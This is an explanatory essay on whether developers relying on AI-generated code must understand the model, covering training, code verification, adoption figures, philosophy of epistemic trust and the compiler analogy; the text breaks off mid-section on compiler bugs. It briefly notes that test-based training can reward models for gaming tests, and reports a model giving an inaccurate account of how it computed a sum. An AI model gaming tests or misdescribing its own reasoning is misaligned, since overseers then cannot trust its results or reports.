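# Whether developers who rely on AI-generated code need to understand the model that wrote it

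## How models write code, and what a developer could understand about them

A code-generating model is a large language model that writes or changes code on request. It may return text for a person to copy, or it may work inside an agent, a program that lets the model open files and run commands. Developers have long relied on code they did not write, from compilers (which translate a program into machine instructions), shared libraries and colleagues. Models are a newer source, and nobody, including the companies that train them, can fully trace how a model arrives at a given line.

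Some people think a developer who has checked AI-generated code can ignore where it came from. Others think it is reckless to rely on a model without understanding it, however good the results have been so far. They disagree partly because "understanding" can mean several quite different things. Telling these apart requires a rough idea of how models produce code and how developers check it.

### From predicting text to writing programs

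A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. In the first stage of training, its makers feed it a large body of existing text and code and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. If a file contains the line `return total / n`, for example, the model receives everything up to the slash and assigns a probability p to the token `n`. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. This penalty does not measure whether the program works. Repeating the process over trillions of tokens produces a model that continues programs plausibly, with the names and idioms that programmers use and also the mistakes they commonly make.

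Later in training, the makers give the model programming tasks that come with tests, run many of its attempts, and change the parameters to make passing attempts more probable and failing ones less so. This is reinforcement learning, and in its simplest form it maximises the average of a reward that equals 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. It strengthens whatever passes, which can include ways of gaming the tests. SWE-bench, a standard measure of coding ability, works in much the same way. The model gets a real codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Models went from low single-digit scores to saturating the benchmark in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

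When a developer sends a request, the trained model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Many current models use the same process to write out a long stretch of reasoning before the code. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce a correct program one time and a faulty one the next.

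An agent runs this process in a loop. The model writes commands as well as code, and the agent's software runs the commands, adds the results to the model's input and asks for the next step. A model can therefore write a function, run the tests, get an error message and revise. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude tried one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Such a loop tends to remove faults that produce an error but can miss those that don't.

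The loop also changes how much of the work a person sees. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes over a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

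### How developers check code

Checking a program requires a specification, a statement of what the program must do. For example, a function that splits a restaurant bill could have this specification: given a total in whole cents and a number of people n, where n is at least one, return n whole-cent amounts that add up to the total and differ from each other by at most one cent.

Suppose a model writes a function that divides the total by n and rounds to the nearest cent. For three people, it correctly splits $9.00 into three shares of $3.00, but it splits $10.00 into three shares of $3.33, which add up to only $9.99. Developers have four main ways of catching this error.

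Developers can read the code, which is called review when a second person does it. Someone reading carefully will notice that rounding throws away the remainder, but this is easy to miss when tired. They can also write tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test with $10.00 exposes the fault, but tests that used only $9.00 would all pass. Finally, they can use static analysis tools, which look for known patterns of error without running the code. Such a tool might warn that n could be zero, but it ordinarily wouldn't detect the missing cent, because whether that is an error depends on what the function is for.

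The last method is proof. A better version of the function divides the total by n, rounds down to get q, and charges one extra cent to r of the people, where r is the remainder. The amounts then add up to r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r, which is the total, for every total and every n from one upwards. A proof covers all inputs, not just the ones somebody tested, and software can check each step. But somebody must write the specification in exact mathematical form, which is easy for a bill and very hard for, say, a website that is meant to be pleasant to use.

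All of these methods are forms of verification, which checks that code meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification is what was wanted. If the diners had agreed that each would pay for their own meal, the proof above would still be sound, but the function would be useless to them.

Verification methods cover some qualities of code better than others. In *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, a keynote talk on how programmers make sense of code, LaToza listed the techniques that developers use to build trust in a model's output. The slide had unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, for functional correctness, but only question marks for performance, maintainability, extensibility and scalability.

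Models now do some of the checking too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can enter the codebase. Anthropic ran this reviewer over past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, given that very good engineers wrote the code, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of those bugs.

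### How much code models write

The large AI developers report the highest figures. In *Cloud Next '26* (2026), Google reported that 75% of its new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Its chief executive had put the share at "more than a quarter" eighteen months before the April figure. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In October 2026 the French trade publication LeMagIT, covering Anthropic's stock-market filing, put the share of Claude's own code that Claude writes at 90% in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave 80% for his company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*.

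These companies sell the tools and have every reason to use them heavily, so their figures may not be typical. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, offers a broader view. In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of its pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. That share was up from 17% in March, and the September count came to 110 million, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In a survey for 2025 by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

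*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from Redwood Research, points out that the fraction also depends on what one counts. The total may or may not include a script that somebody runs once and deletes. The share of lines written by AI also doesn't measure its share of the work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers still steer their agents a good deal. In the six months covered by OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

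How much of this code anyone reads matters more to the question of understanding, but there is less evidence about it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms and compared early and late adopters of AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, but when firms used agents, the gains did not fully carry through to their output because review became the bottleneck. People in these firms were still reviewing code and finding things to object to, as reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

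Other developers have stopped reading the code that models write for them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this practice "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X. He described accepting every change the model proposed without looking at it, and pasting error messages back into the chat until they went away. The aim was to "forget that the code even exists". He recommended this for throwaway weekend projects, but people have since applied both the term and the habit far more widely. In the strict sense, vibe coding means accepting code unread. It is the fullest form of reliance on a model, because the developer's confidence in the code can come only from the program's behaviour or the model's reputation.

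Review practices vary widely between vibe coding and line-by-line review. An engineer may, for example, approve a change after glancing at the tests. A company's statistics may count an approval the same way whether the engineer studied the change for an hour or just clicked a button. One Anthropic employee, describing days when everything breaks, told the company, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

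### Four things a developer might understand

Saying that developers should understand the AI behind their code could mean that they should understand the code or the model that wrote it. Understanding the model could mean knowing how it works, how well it has performed, or what is promised about it. The definitions below use "generator" for anything that produces code from an input, whether a compiler, a template tool, a model or a person.

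| | Definition | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the mechanism | Knowing how the model computes its output: its architecture, training and internal processing | Why did the model round here instead of keeping the remainder? |
| Knowledge of the error profile | Knowing which mistakes a generator tends to make, how often and on which tasks, whatever their cause | How often does this model lose a cent when it handles money? |
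| Knowledge of the contract | Knowing what a generator guarantees about its output for a given input, and what it leaves open | Will the same request give the same function tomorrow? |
| Understanding of the code | Being able to explain what a program does and why, and to predict what a change to it would do | What will this function do if n is zero? |

How much a developer can know about a model's mechanism depends on the level of detail. Anyone can learn the general design of language models from textbooks, and the account of training and sampling above covers a small part of it. The data and recipe behind a particular commercial model are mostly trade secrets. No one can currently know in full the internal processing that led to a particular line of code, which makes the model epistemically opaque, meaning that its users do not know all the steps that bear on whether the result is right.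 Requiring developers to understand the mechanism is therefore a modest demand if it covers only the general design, but an impossible one if it extends to trade secrets or the model's internal processing.

A model's error profile is the share of programs in which each type of fault appears, for each type of task. In principle, one could list these frequencies without any theory. But a language model's profile is uneven and does not follow human intuitions about what is hard. Brockman calls the technology "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks and still poor at some very basic ones. The profile also goes out of date. On the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026. An engineer who had carefully assessed the model's weaknesses in November would have had to reassess them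 by spring.

A code generator's guarantees are separate from its usual performance. Under "design by contract", as LaToza summarises it, programmers need to know only a component's input and output behaviour, not its implementation. The specification above could serve as such a contract for the bill-splitting function, but the model that wrote the function comes with far fewer guarantees. Some providers can guarantee that a complete reply will fit a stated data format, because their software blocks any token that would break the format. No comparable guarantee covers whether the program in the reply is correct. Knowing the model's contract therefore mostly tells a developer what isn't guaranteed.

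Understanding the code concerns only the program. It involves answering questions that developers find hard, such as those LaToza and a colleague collected: what the code does in a particular case, why somebody wrote it this way, whether an oddity was intentional, and what else will break if it changes. This takes more than following each line. In an earlier study that LaToza quotes, less experienced developers spent ten minutes or more reading one function and could then recite its steps accurately. An experienced developer said after a minute, "Well, this is just updating a cache". That developer had identified the function's purpose, and knowing the purpose makes it possible to predict what a change would do.

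Many people have one of the four without the others. For example, an engineer may be able to explain attention layers and write out their equations. These layers are the parts of a language model that process each token using a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. The same engineer would have to guess whether this month's model is worse at time zones or at currency, because the equations are the same whether a model is good or bad at either.

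A second developer has used the same model every day for a year. They know that it handles web forms well, that it invents options for obscure libraries, and that its date arithmetic needs checking. They have never heard of attention and may wrongly believe that the model looks up its answers in a database, but they still predict its performance well.

An open-source maintainer may receive a twenty-line patch from an unknown account and understand every line, including why the change works and what it would break, without being able to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Understanding this patch would not help them with the next one from the same source.

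Someone can also understand the contract without understanding the rest. A company lawyer who has read the provider's terms may know exactly what the provider promises without being able to read code or ever having seen the model fail.

An example from Anthropic's study of coding sessions complicates the scheme a little. An accountant who has never used Python tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches a month-end case that the script mishandles. This person may have none of the four, but understands the problem well enough to specify the script and check the result. In the study, this kind of understanding was associated with success. Sessions that a classifier rated as novice reached verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, against 28–33% for intermediate users and above. A background in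 software mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success in 34% and everyone else in 29%. These findings deserve some caution, because a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and nobody followed the code after the session ended. Passing tests on the day is also a weaker standard than working for three years. Still, knowing what one wants from the code is a separate asset that knowledge about the model does not replace.

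The four are related in practice, even though a developer can have one without another. Someone who knows that software samples a model's output at random has a reason to distrust a single good result, and someone who reads a lot of a model's code will learn its error profile along the way. Knowing the mechanism might be useful because it leads to better guesses about errors, or it might be a slow way to learn what a week of careful testing would teach. A person could also consistently hold that developers must read every line they ship but need to know nothing about models.

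A developer relies on generated code when they use it without having confirmed for themselves that it is right. The reliance is justified if they have good enough reason to expect the code to do its job, given how much harm a failure would do. A rounding fault that loses a cent matters little in a weekend project. In a payroll system, repeated over thousands of employees and many months, the same fault loses much more money, and a rounding fault in flight-control software could kill people. Which of the four (knowledge of the mechanism, of the error profile and of the contract, and understanding of the code) justified reliance requires may therefore depend on the use.

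## Whether reliance without understanding can be justified

A developer who relies on a model's code believes, roughly, that the code does what they asked for. They base this belief on the model's competence, without having the evidence for it themselves, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. People depend on doctors and mechanics in this way, and hardly anyone considers them irrational for it. Whether relying on a code-generating model can be justified on the same grounds depends on why relying on doctors and mechanics is acceptable.

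### Relying on someone else's evidence

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person with no evidence for a claim can still believe it rationally, because they may have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. For example, a patient who cannot read a scan may accept a cardiologist's diagnosis because they know that the cardiologist trained for years and is well regarded by other doctors. Hardwig thinks this holds even if the person could never learn to do the expert's job and would not understand the evidence if the expert explained it. Hardwig himself, who describes a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", accepts relativity physics on this basis.

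His argument can be put in four steps:

1. Nobody can gather the evidence for more than a small part of what they need to believe.
2. Someone who refused all dependence on others would therefore end up with worse beliefs than someone who relied on competent sources.
3. People can have good reasons to think a source competent without being able to follow its reasoning.
4. So it can be rational to rely on a source that one does not understand.

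Hardwig supports the first step with a particle physics paper that has 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, after others had spent about as long on the equipment. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. On the second step, he says that anyone who tried to be independent on every question would hold only "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. The opposite view would also oddly imply that the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

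The second step of Hardwig's argument gives only limited support to relying on a model, because it concerns people who refuse all dependence, and Hardwig says he can choose where to be independent. A developer who rejected every compiler, library and colleague would get little done, but one who rejects only code-generating models can still write the function by hand. Whether that developer is worse off depends on how many faults they and the model would each introduce, and on what else they could have done with the time. Hardwig's argument therefore leaves open whether it is rational to rely on a code-generating model, although it shows that relying on an opaque source can be.

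Hardwig also requires a chain of such appeals to end with someone who has the evidence for p, which is a harder condition to meet. This is because B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for p itself. If three engineers each approve a function because they assume one of the others has tested it, and nobody has, their approvals provide no evidence that it works.

In the bill-splitting example, p is the claim that the function splits every bill correctly. The company that trained the model has evidence about how often the model's functions are right, but nobody there has seen this one. If the developer hasn't read or tested it either, the model is the only candidate left to end the chain.

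### Whether a model is an instrument, an expert or neither

People disagree about whether a model can have reasons. Some think that having a reason requires beliefs, and that a system which draws tokens from a probability distribution has none. Others point out that current models write out long arguments before they write code, and that these arguments often support the code rather well. But when an agent runs tests, it leaves a log of the results, which is evidence about the code whether or not the model has reasons.

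Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning models, which include language models, fit neither of two kinds of instrument that scientists can justifiably rely on. The first kind is reliable because a stable physical process links its reading to the world. In a Geiger counter, for example, a charged particle passing through the gas necessarily sets off a cascade of electrons. Such processes justified people in using thermometers and telescopes long before anyone could explain them. The second kind is the computer simulation, which users trust because people understand the mathematical methods it carries out and know when those methods apply. According to Duede, no physical process connects a trained model's output to what the output is about, and nobody knows the general rules that its parameters implement.

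The other familiar answer is that a model is like an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Reputation and review are evidence that there are good reasons to believe the theorem, and the physicist can rely on them because the proof exists and competent people can read it. Duede grants for the sake of argument that a model has reasons for its output, but the comparison with experts fails because nobody can inspect those reasons to tell whether they are good.

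This argument is strongest when a model's output is a bare claim, such as a prediction. Duede accepts that opacity does no harm where people can verify the output independently. A program gives its reader more to examine than a prediction does. A developer can read the bill-splitting function and see why the amounts must add up to the total, whether the model had that reason, a different one or none. The dispute about whether models have reasons therefore matters mainly for code that nobody has read or tested, as in vibe coding.

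Duede also denies that a good record is enough on its own. The record of deep learning in general is of little use, partly because nobody has counted the failed attempts. Scientists rightly look at the particular model instead. But two models with equal scores on the same test can behave very differently in use, and kinds of input that are each rare can be common when taken together, so even a large test misses many of them.

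Code has plenty of rare cases, so this objection applies to it too. The objection also explains why testing a model is harder than testing a thermometer. Someone who has checked a thermometer at 20 and 30 degrees can reasonably trust it at 25, because mercury expands smoothly. Programming tasks aren't related in such a regular way. A model may sort a list correctly and still fail when two entries tie. Still, the objection shows only that a model's record supports conclusions about similar tasks, and that people can misjudge which tasks are similar. Duede doesn't conclude that reliance on these models is unjustified, only that its justification is of a new kind, which will have to come from studying models by observation and experiment.

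### What a layperson can learn about a source

Hardwig wrote as if a layperson's trust in an expert were largely blind, since only someone with the expert's knowledge could judge the expert. Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that people who lack an expert's reasons can still have their own reasons to think the expert's are good. He considered a novice choosing between two rival experts and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: how each argues, whether other experts agree, each one's qualifications and ratings, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

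Goldman thought the last of these might be the most useful, but novices who cannot answer a field's questions seem unable to tell who has answered them correctly. He replied that a question may be hard to answer at one time and easy at another. In 2001, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A novice who watches someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning what it is.

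Many claims about code are easy to check. When Claude blamed an obscure debugging flag for the crashes at Anthropic, someone who had never heard of the flag could see that the crashes stopped. Other claims become easy to check only after a long time, or never. A mistake in how code handles leap years may stay hidden until 29 February, and a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. A developer who judges a model only by what they see will therefore tend to overrate it on security and other qualities whose failures are slow to appear.

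Agreement between sources is also easy to overrate. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's credibility. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct programs and 30% of faulty ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Approval from a second reviewer with the same rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, multiplies the odds by 3 again. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the second approval leaves the odds unchanged. When one model reviews another's code, the effect of its approval will usually fall somewhere in between, depending on how many mistakes the two models share.

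Interests matter because much of the published evidence about models comes from the companies that sell them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Hardwig argues that bias matters more to laypeople than to an expert's peers, because peers can test the expert's arguments. Likewise, an engineer who can judge the generated code has less need to worry about where the model's reputation came from than one who can't.

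Of the five, the way a source argues is probably the worst guide to a language model's reliability, because models write quickly and smoothly even when they are wrong. Goldman allowed that a quick and smooth reply might be a weak sign of expertise, but warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply the same way.

### Opacity and what can be made transparent

Much of the debate about opaque software began with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) treated epistemic opacity as relative to a person and a time, since it depends on which of the relevant steps the person knows. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know all of those steps. A short program may be opaque to a beginner but transparent to an engineer who knows the processor. A long simulation is essentially opaque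 to every human, since nobody could work through billions of steps.

Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. The review of it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes two sources of opacity: a computation may be too fast for people to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links its inputs to its outputs. A language model is opaque in both ways. Slowing it down would solve only the first problem, because someone who watched every multiplication would still not know why those multiplications produced code with a rounding error.

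Some kinds of transparency are also easier to get than others. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the program's code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the data and hardware used.

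For a code-generating model, functional transparency means knowing both the algorithm that trains the model and the algorithm the model learns. Its makers know the first but mostly don't know the second. They can read the software that multiplies the model's parameters, but they lack structural transparency in Creel's sense, which requires understanding how the code produces the result. Run transparency is the most practical of the three, because a team can record which version of the model it used, the full request, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. The record won't explain why the model made a mistake, but it will often show that the agent never opened a file it needed, such as one containing rounding rules.

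Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal computations, have identified some of what models learn. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of their models that appeared in response to mistakes in code in several programming languages. When they strongly suppressed it, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. The company's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how a later model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

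This impressive work is still a long way from explaining how a model wrote a real program. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the short prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. A change to a codebase may run to thousands of tokens, each of which depends on those before it, and nobody can yet trace all of that. The addition example also suggests some caution about asking a model why it wrote what it did. Its answer may explain the code well, which a developer can check, without accurately describing how the model produced it.

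Creel thinks it is too early to give up on transparency, because scientists need it for explanations and because it helps people find results caused by quirks of the software. In a well-known experiment that supports her view, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it relied on the snow. Far more of the students who took part spotted the problem once they could see which parts of each picture had influenced the answer. A test set with snow behind only the wolves would have missed the problem. But testing the classifier on pictures of huskies in snow would also have revealed it, so well-chosen tests are another way to find out when a system fails, besides knowing how it works.

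### Reliability in place of transparency

Someone who cannot follow the steps of a process might instead ask whether it usually gives the right result. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Goldman, who developed the view in the 1970s, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A lucky cup from a bad machine may taste just as good, but someone who owns a reliable machine is more likely to get a good cup next time.

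Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted this idea to simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On their definition, a person's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computer simulation, which is one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They named four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation:** checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the real world.
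- **Robustness analysis:** seeing whether several differently built models agree on a result.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations:** learning which methods have worked before and which have failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the field, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also made an important change to the original theory. Under ordinary reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody has any idea that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a checking method should be able to give reasons for thinking that the method works. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

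This change matters a lot for developers. Suppose someone picks a model at random, ships its code unread, and happens to have picked an excellent model. An ordinary reliabilist could say that this person's belief in the code was justified all along. That may be a defensible use of "justified", but it doesn't help someone decide whether to ship, because they can act only on the information they have. A standard for developers has to require some evidence of reliability.

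In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and behaviour on unfamiliar data. The second is whether the system properly uses the field's concepts and theories. The third is how the wider community has received it, for example whether others have replicated its results. For a model that writes payroll code, these might be its test results on payroll tasks, whether its programs follow the tax rules, and whether other firms have found the same error rates.

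Durán drops the demand for transparency both because nobody can meet it and because meeting it would not be enough to justify believing a model's output. His example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photographs. They reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network on random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was sound. Showing which facial measurements produced each answer would still not have justified believing that a particular person was a criminal, because the project had no scientific basis for linking faces to crime.

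The example counts against relying on a single accuracy score at least as much as it counts against transparency. For code, it suggests asking what a benchmark measures, since a model can pass nearly every test while writing code that is slow or hard to maintain if the tests don't cover those qualities. But the example doesn't show that looking inside a model is useless. Durán concedes in a note that a supporter of transparency could look inside the network to show that it had ignored everything relevant to criminality, and that would have been a good reason to reject its answers.

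Humphreys has raised a more serious problem for any view based on success rates. A system may fail very rarely but so badly that nobody should still call it reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its software tried to store a 64-bit number that was too large for a 16-bit space. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

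Durán replies that after such failures people should re-examine the evidence that made them call the system reliable, which may be incomplete, wrong or valid only under other conditions. If the same serious error appears again when the system runs under similar conditions, it is probably systematic and not bad luck. This advice is useful for a model, since a developer can repeat a request several times and see whether the same fault returns. As one of the paper's reviewers pointed out, it would not have helped the Ariane engineers after the launch.

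Part of the difficulty disappears if one considers how much harm failures cause as well as how often they occur. A fault that occurs in 5% of programs and costs $100 has an expected cost of $5 per program. One that occurs in 0.1% of programs and costs $1 million has an expected cost of $1,000. A developer could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second, although the second occurs less often. Developers are also least likely to have encountered very rare failures, so in dangerous uses a good record is not enough without checks on the particular program.

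### Which process is supposed to be reliable?

Reliabilism faces the generality problem, which is that any particular event belongs to many kinds of process, each with its own success rate. Suppose a developer asks a model for an SQL migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, to split a column of full names into first names and surnames. The developer's team has records of 1,000 earlier tasks with the same model. The figures below are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each rate is, assuming that the recorded tasks are a fair sample.

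| Description of the process | Correct results | Success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model on any coding task | 920 of 1,000 | 92% | 90–94% |
| This model on SQL migrations | 35 of 50 | 70% | 55–82% |
| This model on SQL migrations, with the team's standard prompt and a successful trial run on a copy of the database | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–99.9% |

All three descriptions fit the new script if it has passed its trial run, so it is unclear whether the process that produced it is 92%, 70% or 95% reliable. The process could be described even more narrowly, as this model answering this request on this afternoon, but that has happened only once, so its success rate is either 0% or 100% and doesn't help predict anything.

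Durán says a reliable process must succeed over "an appropriate range of cases", but gives no general rule for choosing the range. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, thinks a theory of reliability needs a method for determining that range. Duede distinguishes the record of deep learning from that of one model, which is a first step, but one model can have many different records, as the example shows.

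A practical rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with good enough statistics. For the script above, 92% is clearly the wrong figure, because the team knows that migrations go worse than other tasks. The third row is the most relevant, but it rests on only 20 cases, and the true rate could easily be as low as 80%. If a failure would only waste an hour of work, that may be good enough. If it could destroy customer records, the team should collect more evidence or examine this script more closely. The rule lets the team make a decision, but it doesn't solve the philosophical problem, since people can disagree about which features of a task matter.

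The example also shows that reliability often depends on more than the model. The prompt and the trial run also contribute to the difference between the second row and the third. A team that switched off the trial run would be using a different and probably worse process, even with the same model. If the provider replaced the model with a new version, all three records would become less relevant, even if the product kept its name.

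Knowing how a model works can help a developer choose the right class. A developer who knows that models learn from existing code will suspect that a rare database system should have its own row in the table. But a colleague who had noticed several failures with that system would suspect the same thing, and both would need the records to find out how large the difference was.

### Whether anyone can have a duty to do the impossible

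A common defence of developers is that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Nobody, including the people who trained the model, can fully trace how it produced a program, so developers can't have a duty to trace it. Humphreys made a similar argument about simulations in 2004, in a passage that Durán quotes. He wrote that since human beings can't get around the limits on what they can follow, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science".

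The argument from "ought implies can" is sound, but it proves less than people sometimes think. A driver whose headlights have failed can't have a duty to see the road at night, but may well have a duty not to drive. Similarly, a developer can obey a rule such as "don't put code into a medical device unless you can explain how it came about" by writing the code some other way, so "ought implies can" doesn't show that the rule is a bad one. To show that, one would have to argue that the rule sacrifices too much for too little safety, or that other evidence would be just as good.

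The principle also excuses people only from what they can't do. A developer can learn the general design of language models in a few days and can keep a record of what an agent did. Some of what is impossible now may become possible, since interpretability researchers can already trace things that nobody could trace a few years ago. Developers can also test code, record failures and find out what others have measured. If they have a duty to do these things, the model's opacity doesn't excuse them from it.

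The better reason not to require developers to trace a model's workings is that they can be justified in relying on its code without doing so. Mercury thermometers were trustworthy before anyone could explain them, and most programmers rely on compilers they couldn't explain. In each case, somebody had good evidence that the tool worked for its intended use. A developer using a model needs similar evidence, such as a relevant record of its performance, checks on the particular program, or both. They don't have to gather it all themselves, because the chain of reliance Hardwig describes can include a colleague who tested the code or a team that kept the records. But if nobody in the chain has tested anything, the developer has no good reason to rely on the code, however well they can explain how language models work.

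## What the comparison with compilers shows

People who think developers can use a model's code without understanding the model often cite compilers as an example. Whether the comparison holds depends on what programmers know about their compilers and whether they could know something similar about a model.

### What a compiler does

A compiler starts with source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C. It splits the text into names, numbers and symbols, and arranges them in a tree that records which operation applies to which values. In the next stage, called optimisation, it rewrites the program to make it faster or smaller, sometimes in hundreds of passes. Finally, it turns the result into instructions for a particular processor.

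A compiler can translate the same source code in many ways. For a line such as `return x + y`, it can put x and y in any of the processor's storage slots, or work out the sum in advance if both values are fixed. But the finished program must do what the source code means. For C, an international standard defines that meaning and lists the cases it leaves open, and the compiler must produce only programs that behave in a way the standard allows for that source code.

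### The argument from compilers

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers do not understand their compilers.
2. They are right to rely on them anyway.
3. Models are like compilers in the respects that matter.
4. So developers do not need to understand models in order to rely on them.

Vivek Haldar made the comparison in *LLMs are compilers*, an essay with examples from early 2023. A compiler turns C++ into machine instructions, and a model turns English into C++. Programmers once had to write assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, but most stopped when compilers became good enough. Haldar pointed out that they now never have to debug a compiler's output, and he expected models to become as reliable "sooner or later". In *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, he also recalled that early programmers had resisted compilers.

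Schmidt (2026), who helps companies adopt AI, often hears senior engineers say that they cannot ship code they do not understand. In *You Already Live in an Illusion. Get Over It*, Schmidt replies that they have done so for their whole careers. For example, a programmer may write one loop inside another and expect the machine to work through every step, when the compiler has replaced both loops with a single instruction that handles many items at once. The programmer's picture of the machine is wrong, but this does no harm. In Schmidt's view, programmers trust their tools because the tools behave in stable ways, and they will trust models once models do too.

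Schmidt is right that most programmers know little about how their compilers work. But the programmer with the two loops knows what the loops will compute, and what the compiler does to them doesn't change that result. The programmer therefore knows a good part of the contract without knowing the mechanism, so the first premise is true only if "understand" means knowing how the compiler works inside.

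### How far compilers deserve trust

Developers rely on compilers "often with blind confidence", according to *Compiler Fuzzing* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019). The paper also reports that the makers of LLVM, one of the two big open-source compiler projects, were fixing about 150 bugs a month. The worst kind is a miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. This happens even without sabotage, such as the tampered compiler that Ken Thompson showed in 1984 could plant a back door.

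*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a search for compiler bugs using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their results. If two compilers agreed and a third did not, the third was probably at fault.

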